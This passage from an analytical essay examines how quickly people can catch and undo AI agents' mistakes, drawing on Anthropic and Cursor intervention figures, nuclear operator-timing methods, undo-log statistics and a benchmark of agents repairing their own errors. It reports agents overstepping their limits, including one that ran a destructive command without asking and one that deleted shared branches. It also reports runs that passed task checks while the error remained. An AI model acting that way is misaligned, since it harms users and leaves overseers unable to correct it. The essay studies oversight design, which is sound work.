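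Experienced users interrupt about 9% of runs. If the same proportions hold for them, they stop the agent to correct or inform it in about 3% of runs. That figure doesn't show how many errors they miss, because it would be the same whether 3% of runs contained an error and users caught every one, or 30% did and users caught one in ten. Telling these cases apart would require inspecting a sample of uninterrupted runs for errors, including silent failures like those that people missed more than half the time in the coding experiment.

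The same ambiguity affects trends. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The natural explanation is that the agent made fewer mistakes, but Claude also judged the successes, so a task containing an error that neither the user nor Claude noticed would count as a success. Experienced users' higher interruption rate could likewise mean that they watch more closely, or only that they attempt harder tasks, and Anthropic suggests both explanations.

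An agent can also stop by itself. Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. About 11% of its pauses were requests for approval or confirmation. These pauses depend on the agent recognising that it might be wrong. The PocketOS agent guessed that its command would affect only the test environment and went ahead without asking.

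These figures describe one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026, and almost half of the tool calls were for software engineering. Programmers can test an agent's work before they release it. Someone whose agent handles invoices or legal letters has fewer ways to check its work, and might interrupt less often even if the agent made more mistakes.

### Figures from Cursor

Cursor has published figures for its automatic review mode, in which a classifier checks an agent's riskier actions before they run. Most actions skip the classifier because the user has already permitted them or they run in an isolated environment. The classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it checks. After a block, the agent receives an explanation and can try something safer, so many blocks never reach the user. About 7% of chats in this mode lead to at least one interruption.

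Cursor's 7% and Anthropic's 5% to 9% measure different events. Cursor counted chats in which the software interrupted the user, while Anthropic counted runs that the user interrupted, and one chat can contain many runs. Cursor's figure measures how often a person receives a warning. A low figure could mean that the agent behaves well or that the classifier misses problems.

### Errors that neither source records

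Whether a mistake appears in either kind of record depends on who noticed it and what they did next.

| What happened to the error | In a public incident list | In the agent's usage log |
|---|---|---|
| The user stopped it in time | Rarely | An interruption, among many made for other reasons |
| The user quietly reversed it later | Rarely | Visible if they used the agent, but not if they restored the file elsewhere |
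| The user noticed too late | Sometimes, if the loss was newsworthy | Often looks like a normal session |
| Nobody noticed | Never | Looks like a success |

The design firm's lost drawings would probably leave no useful trace in incident records or usage logs. Few journalists would report on a missing folder, and the agent's log would show a clean-up on Friday night that finished without interruption. The log would look the same if the bin had kept its contents for three days and the owner had restored the drawings on Monday through the storage service.

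Companies can also draw on their own incident logs, which can include mistakes that staff caught before anyone outside heard of them. Anthropic published examples adapted from its log to explain what its automatic approval mode should block. In one, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work on a program. The agent searched the shared copy of the program for branches with matching names and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

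Wang and colleagues recommend that public incident lists record the agent's level of autonomy, the number of actions since the last human input, whether a checkpoint existed, whether anyone could undo the outcome, and who was harmed. Such a record would be far more useful if it also gave the times when the agent acted, when somebody noticed, and when the undo took effect. The PocketOS entry would show that the agent acted on Friday afternoon, somebody noticed within ten minutes, and the undo took effect on Sunday.

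## How an agent could estimate a correction window people can use

Nuclear engineers assess whether operators can correct a fault in time by comparing the time available with the time the correction requires, plus a margin. An agent could make the same comparison before it acts, though it would have far less information about its overseer than nuclear engineers have about a plant's operators.

### Time available and time required

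A fire at a nuclear plant can disable equipment that keeps the reactor safely shut down, so staff may have to operate valves or switches by hand. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides when a plant may rely on this. Its guide for reviewers, *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007), describes an analysis with four steps:

1. Estimate the time available, from the first cue that staff need to act until harm occurs.
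2. Estimate the time required to diagnose the problem, travel to the equipment, operate it and check the result.
3. Compare the two.
4. Allow for delays that the second step leaves out, such as a locked door, a faulty radio or a slower crew.

An action that passes the first three steps is feasible. It is reliable only if it also passes the fourth, which requires that different crews could repeatedly complete it in time. A crew that succeeds once in three attempts has shown only that the action is feasible.

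A timed demonstration has to support the estimate of required time. The plant picks an established crew at random, and may not restrict the choice to crews that trained recently. It leaves tools in their usual places and doesn't loosen valves that tend to be stiff. The crew responds to simulated signals, finds the right procedure, summons colleagues from wherever they normally work and puts on any protective gear. If the crew runs out of time, the plant can store tools closer or assign more people and try again, or show that its estimate of the available time was too cautious. If neither works, it has to rely on other protection, such as fire barriers and automatic sprinklers.

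An expert panel suggested in 2004 that plants allow twice the demonstrated time, but the NRC doesn't treat this as a rule. Whether doubling is enough depends on how much people's response times vary. If response times follow a lognormal distribution, twice the median covers about 93% of people when sigma is 0.48, as it seems to be for drivers, but only 76% when sigma is 1.

Jefferson, Coles and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability*, warn that a single figure, such as the mean or the 95th percentile, can hide the risk that comes from variation among crews and conditions. They favour comparing the whole distribution of time required with that of time available. The NRC model they build on adds a separate probability of mental error, because a crew with plenty of time can still misjudge the situation. An overseer with plenty of time can likewise restore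 the wrong version of a file.

A related formula appears in Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents*:

P(no response in time) = 1 − Φ(ln((W − m)/median)/sigma)

Here W is the time available and m is the time needed to operate the equipment. The median and sigma describe how long crews take to respond before they start operating it. Apart from subtracting m, this is the same calculation that gave the share of overseers who finish an undo within the correction window.

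Nuclear designers try not to depend on people when time is short. In *Early initiation of safety systems*, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation advises that safety systems should keep a facility within its limits for about 30 minutes without operator action. The 1984 edition of an American Nuclear Society standard gave simple timing requirements for choosing between an operator and an automatic system, according to *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*. The current edition, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2024), also covers validating and tracking the required times, which can change when equipment or staff change.

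In *Item B-17*, the NRC assumed that trained operators would fail about once in 100 attempts in the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later, compared with once in 10,000 for automatic controls. It made these rough assumptions to set priorities, and it eventually closed the issue without new requirements.

### A procedure for agents

An agent using the nuclear method must count the wait for a cue as part of the time required. The NRC starts timing at the first cue, but an agent's correction window starts with the action, and the overseer may get no cue for hours. Nuclear plants have a milder version of this problem. The NRC warns that operators may miss a change whose only sign is a different indicator light, and suggests posting someone beside the equipment or telling operators to check the light often.

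An agent could adapt the method using the procedure below, which is a proposal that has not been tested as a whole. Nuclear plants already use the comparison, and researchers have tested a few of the other parts with agents.

1. Find out when the undo path really expires.
2. Estimate how long this overseer would take to complete the undo, and how likely they are never to notice the error.
3. Choose the share of mistakes that the overseer should be able to correct, such as 90%, or more if mistakes are costly.
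4. Calculate the chance of a correction within the window and compare it with that share.
5. Act if the chance is high enough. If it isn't, hold the action, extend the window, slow down or ask first.

For the first step, the agent should use the shortest plausible window, because a full bin or a colleague's edits can end it early. The window can also depend on how the change is made. Railway's 48-hour window, for example, covered only deletions made through its website. Standard tool labels help little. Waghmare and Sufi point out that the Model Context Protocol lets a tool's maker mark the tool as read-only or destructive, but has no label for how long a change stays reversible or who may reverse it.

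An agent can sometimes make an action reversible by copying the data first. Under Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, the system must confirm the copy before the agent acts. If copying fails, the action returns to its original class, which may require approval.

For the second step, the agent needs to know whether the overseer is present, which device they have, how they receive notices and how quickly they have responded before. Presence usually matters most, because an absence can last days, while the other factors change the response time by seconds or minutes. The best guide to those other factors is how quickly the same person has responded in the same program, but the agent will have few such timings for most people.

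Predicting what an individual will do is hard even with detailed records. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* recorded 20 people doing 400 tasks with a web agent and trained models to predict the steps at which a user would intervene. The best model scored 0.30 on F1, a measure that has a maximum of 1 and falls both when a model misses interventions and when it predicts ones that don't happen. Predicting an intervention at every step scored 0.26.

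One group of users intervened so rarely that the researchers had only 11 examples. A model adapted to a more active group predicted this group's behaviour better than a model adapted to its own data. An agent could likewise start with data from many people in similar conditions and give more weight to the user's own response times as they accumulate. However, these models predicted whether someone would step in, not how long they would take to do it.

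In the last step, the best response depends on why the estimate falls short.

| Reason the overseer would probably fail | Response most likely to help |
|---|---|
| They are away, and the action can wait | Hold the action until they return |
| They are present, but the control takes long to reach | Add a shortcut or extend the window |
| The agent repeats the action faster than they can check it | Slow down, or pause after the first few |
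| They would probably never notice the error | Ask first, or make the notice clearer |
| No undo path exists | Ask first |

### Three users and a cancelled order

An office manager's agent finds what looks like a duplicate furniture order and plans to cancel it. The supplier lets customers reinstate an order within five minutes of cancelling it. The manager wants a 90% chance of being able to correct a mistake.

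One possible manager is at the desk with a mouse, a second is at the desk with a screen reader, and a third is away without a phone. We assume that each never notices 3% of mistakes and has lognormal response times with a sigma of 0.8. The chance of a correction is 0.97 × Φ(ln((300 − m)/median)/0.8), with times in seconds. The inputs are illustrative, although the two minutes for the screen reader user are close to the average that blind and low-vision participants needed for file and settings tasks.

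| | At the desk, with a mouse | At the desk, with a screen reader | Away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time to notice, understand and decide | 60 s | 80 s | 3 h |
| Time to reach the control and complete the undo (m) | 10 s | 120 s | 10 s |
| Chance of a correction within five minutes | 95% | 82% | Almost zero |
| Window needed for 90% | 3 min 23 s | 6 min 17 s | About 9 h 40 min |

For the mouse user, the agent can cancel the order and send a notice. For the screen reader user, it would need a correction window about 80 seconds longer, which only the supplier could grant. A keyboard shortcut that cut the two minutes to 20 seconds would also work and would raise the chance to 91%. If neither is possible, the agent should ask before cancelling.

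If the supplier accepts cancellations until the next day, the agent can wait until the manager is back to cancel the order, so that the five-minute correction window starts when someone can use it. If the deadline is in an hour, leaving the order in place may be the smaller mistake, since the firm can probably return the extra furniture.

The mouse user's 95% chance falls to 84% if the true median is 120 seconds, and to 85% if there is a 10% chance that the manager has just left the desk. To keep it above 90%, the agent would have to be about 95% sure that the manager was there. Recent typing isn't enough evidence for that, because a person can walk away a second after the last keystroke.

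### Why undo logs make people look fast

A product's records of past undos leave out everyone who was too slow, so estimates based on them can be too short. Suppose ten people notice a mistake and would need 10, 15, 20, 25, 40, 60, 90, 120, 240 and 600 seconds to undo it. The median is 50 seconds. If the window lasts 30 seconds, the log contains only the first four times, and their median is 17.5 seconds.

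Six people in ten failed to undo the action in time, but a designer reading this log would see only undos that took 25 seconds or less and might conclude that 30 seconds was generous. If the designer shortened the window to 20 seconds, the median in the next log would be 15 seconds, which would look like a reason to shorten the window again.

A better log would include the six failures, recording for each that the person had not finished after 30 seconds. Survival analysis, a set of methods common in medical trials, can use such incomplete times. With a 30-second window, it would correctly show that 60% of people need longer, but estimating how much longer would require giving some people longer windows.

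Suppose ten more people with the same ten completion times get five minutes. The combined log now has 13 completed undos, and their median is 25 seconds, still half the true median. Survival analysis instead measures, at each moment, how many people finish as a share of those who are unfinished and still have time left. By 25 seconds, 40% have finished. After 30 seconds, six people still have time, and one of them finishes at 40 seconds, so the unfinished share falls from 60% to 50%. It reaches 40% at 60 seconds and 10% at 240.

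| Method | Estimated median |
|---|---|
| Completed undos, 30-second window only | 17.5 s |
| Completed undos, both windows | 25 s |
| Survival analysis, both windows | 40–60 s |
| True times | 50 s |

The calculation works only if the length of a window doesn't depend on how fast the person is. An agent that gave slower people longer windows would therefore damage the data it was learning from. A product could avoid this by choosing window lengths at random, but never shorter than the person needs. A window doesn't provide much information about times longer than itself, so even with data from the five-minute group, the agent can't distinguish someone who needs ten minutes from someone who needs a day.

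A longer window has little downside when the product only has to keep an old file. It has more downside for an email, because it delays delivery. In either case, the product could record late attempts to undo an action, such as a click on an expired Undo button or a visit to an empty bin.

### Errors that leave no undo

Survival analysis is also difficult to apply because an action that was never undone may have been correct. If an agent takes 1,000 actions and its overseer reverses 20, treating the other 980 as corrections that haven't happened yet would make the overseer look very slow. But ignoring them would hide every error the overseer missed.

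The same ambiguity affects whole groups of people. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* left one group out of training and testing, people who almost always let the agent finish alone, because their data contained no interventions to predict. That was reasonable for a study of predicting interventions, but an agent that learned only from people who intervene would know the least about this group, who are the overseers most likely to miss its mistakes.

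Seeded errors could separate the possibilities. These are harmless mistakes that the deployer plants, such as a test file in the wrong folder, recording what each mistake is and when it was made. Suppose that out of 50 seeded errors, the overseer corrects 20 in time, notices 15 too late and hasn't noticed the other 15 after a month. The probability that the overseer never notices an error is then about 30%. If the overseer also corrects 40% of real errors in time, the 20 undos in the log imply about 50 real errors. With only 50 seeded errors, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 37 to 72.

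That estimate also assumes that real errors are as easy to notice as seeded ones. Dissanayake and colleagues seeded silent defects in their coding experiment, and detection varied widely between tasks. The seeded errors would therefore need to resemble the agent's real mistakes in kind and in how hard they are to notice. No study has tried this in everyday use of an agent.

Seeding may also change the behaviour it measures. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. One had started to check more carefully after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. An overseer who discovers planted errors may similarly become more alert, so the estimated never-notice probability would be too low for ordinary use. Users should agree to seeding in advance, and the product should reveal and reverse each seed after a fixed time. Even then, seeding would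 take up some of users' time and might reduce their trust.

### Comparing the design choices

An accurate estimate helps only if the product can do something when the window is too short. Some of the main options have much more evidence behind them than others.

| Design | What it improves | Tests with AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Start the clock when the user acknowledges the notice | Removes delivery time from correction time | None |
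| Extend the window on request | Gives more time to someone who has noticed | None |
| Show each action briefly before it runs | Adds a short hold | One small study of a complete system |
| Rehearse the stop and undo | Shortens the time to reach a working control | None, though nuclear plants use rehearsals |
| Detect failures automatically | Shortens detection latency | A proposal, with no results for overseers |
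| Let the agent correct its own errors | May remove the need for an overseer to act | A large benchmark, with low success rates |

Starting the correction window when someone acknowledged the notice would have saved the design firm's folder. But people can dismiss a message without understanding it, much as distracted drivers put their hands back on the wheel before they understood the situation. Opening the affected folder would be a better sign of understanding than clicking OK. The product also needs a rule for notices that nobody acknowledges, since it would otherwise have to store old files or hold actions forever.

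The web accessibility rules already support extending a time limit on request. But users have to know that the limit is running to ask for more time, so this would not have helped the firm's owner over the weekend.

*CowPilot* (Ou, Huq and colleagues, 2025) tested a short delay before every action. Its web agent highlights the button it intends to press, explains why, and goes ahead after at most five seconds unless the user objects. The user can also pause the agent, do a few steps by hand and then let it continue. On 27 tasks, the agent succeeded 48% of the time alone and 95% with a person watching, while people working alone succeeded 89% of the time. The person watching did an average of 1.1 of the 7.5 steps in a task.

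These results show the value of an attentive human partner, but not of the five-second delay itself. Ou and colleagues didn't test other delays, and the only users were three of the paper's authors, who knew the system well. The method also requires users to watch constantly, which the researchers want to avoid in future versions. Five seconds would be too short for many screen reader users, who might still be listening to the explanation when the agent acted.

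Rehearsal addresses the problem Summer Yue had when her messages failed to stop OpenClaw. A user could practise stopping a harmless run and restoring a test file with the phone or screen reader they normally use. As in the NRC's demonstrations, nobody should open the right page for them beforehand. The user would need to practise again after a major redesign, because the buttons may have moved.

Automatic detection could help with errors that produce no alert. In *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* (2025), the non-profit Partnership on AI proposes software that monitors an agent as it works and halts it or calls a person when something looks wrong. The need for such monitoring would depend on the stakes, whether people can reverse the action, and what the agent is able to do. Like OpenAI's Model Spec, the proposal treats all deletions alike.

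Partnership on AI acknowledges that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent and that a badly calibrated monitor may overwhelm users. False alarms are a serious problem when errors are rare. Suppose 1% of an agent's 10,000 actions are wrong, and a monitor catches 90% of the errors but also flags 5% of the correct actions. It would raise 585 alarms, of which 495 would be false. An overseer who learned to ignore them could notice fewer errors than before.

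### Whether agents can correct their own errors

If an agent could reliably repair its own mistakes, the overseer's speed would matter much less. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) collected 129 errors that agents made in simulated customer service, software and personal app tasks. It restored the situation just after each error and had 12 models continue from there, in 5,760 runs.

The models received no help, a notice that an earlier action was wrong, the location of the error, or a repair plan. To recover completely, a model had to correct the error, finish the task and leave protected data intact. In tasks with a simulated user, it also had to tell the user about the error. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, tried to correct 75 of the 129 errors.

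| Help given | GPT-6.1-sol: corrected | GPT-6.1-sol: complete recovery | All models: corrected | All models: complete recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| Notice of an error | 21% | 15% | 2% | 2% |
| Location of the error | 27% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| Repair plan | 43% | 27% | 11% | 5% |

These rates include 15 errors that were impossible to fix and 57 for which the researchers knew no fix. On the customer service and software errors with a known fix, the best model still completed only 54% of recoveries with a plan. Ten of the models were open-weight, and GPT-6.1-sol did much better than most of them, so stronger models could well raise these rates.

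For now, telling an agent that something is wrong usually isn't enough to get the damage repaired. The overseer may have to supply a plan, which takes longer than pressing Undo. They also need to check the result. In the personal app tasks, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the task's own test left the original error in place, including a duplicate payment in some runs. In the software tasks, of the 84 runs that had a plan and corrected the error, 13 later reversed the correction.

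An agent can still help by reporting an error that it doesn't fix. In the customer service tasks, GPT-6.1-sol told the user about the error in 74% of its runs without a plan. No other model did so in more than 6%. Reporting the error quickly could let the overseer learn of it hours sooner, but this helps only if the error can still be undone.

Dokme and colleagues also examined 30 of the software task histories to find out when repair became impossible. In all nine cases where they could identify the moment, the erroneous action itself made repair impossible. In 14 others, the error was still fixable at the end. These simulated tasks had no bins that emptied on a timer, so the pattern may not hold for real products. But when the error itself closes the correction window, an agent can help its overseer only by asking or waiting before it acts. Dokme and colleagues found that asking takes some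 extra work. In the customer service tasks, GPT-6.1-sol's complete recoveries took a median of 15 model calls when it had a plan that told it to ask first, and 11 when it had no plan.

### Objections to waiting for people

Most of an agent's actions are correct, so most holds only add delay. CowPilot's five-second delay could add about half a minute to a typical task, and a hold until Monday could make an agent useless over the weekend. A hold is worthwhile only if the delay costs less than the expected loss it prevents. If an agent makes a $500 mistake once in 100 actions, and a hold raises the chance of correction from 5% to 90%, the hold saves an average of $4.25 per action. Where an action can be undone, a longer undo period avoids the delay.

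More questions and notices could also wear people out. An agent could limit them to actions that its overseer would probably fail to correct in time, and simply log the others in a history. Some evidence suggests that people like selective questions. PlowPilot, a version of CowPilot that asks for input only when its model predicts the user will intervene, received ratings 36.8% higher on average than the original. But only four of the 16 participants had used both versions, and the ratings covered matters such as effort and control, not how many errors people caught. Selective questions can also come at the wrong moments, as Morae's often did.

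An agent rewarded for finishing tasks also has a conflict of interest, because it will finish more of them if it estimates that people respond quickly. Its developer has a similar incentive, since a product that seldom waits looks more capable. Nuclear plants likewise benefit from showing that their staff are fast enough, which is a good reason for the NRC to want randomly chosen crews. For agents, a separate program could make the estimate, use a cautious figure when data are scarce, and check its predictions against seeded errors. If it predicted a 90% chance of correction and overseers corrected only 70% of those errors, the agent would have to wait longer.

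That check would be slow for any one person. Confirming a 90% success rate would take 29 corrected seeds in a row, just as a study would need 29 successful participants. At one seed every two weeks, this would take more than a year, and the overseer's job, phone or eyesight might change in that time. Personal estimates will therefore have to rely heavily on other people's data, which will introduce errors for anyone unusual.

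Privacy is the hardest of these problems because the most useful information is also sensitive. Detecting a screen reader can reveal a disability, and a record of absences can reveal when a home is empty. An employer could use response times to judge staff. Ou and colleagues warn that tracking users' actions, as CowPilot does after a user rejects a step, may expose sensitive information to thieves.

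An agent can avoid some of this privacy risk by asking people how much time they want, but not why, as Android does in its setting for temporary messages. It could also keep the timings on the user's device and share only the window it needs, although an unusually long window may still suggest a disability or an absence. Giving everyone the same longer window would reveal nothing about any individual, but it would delay everyone's email.
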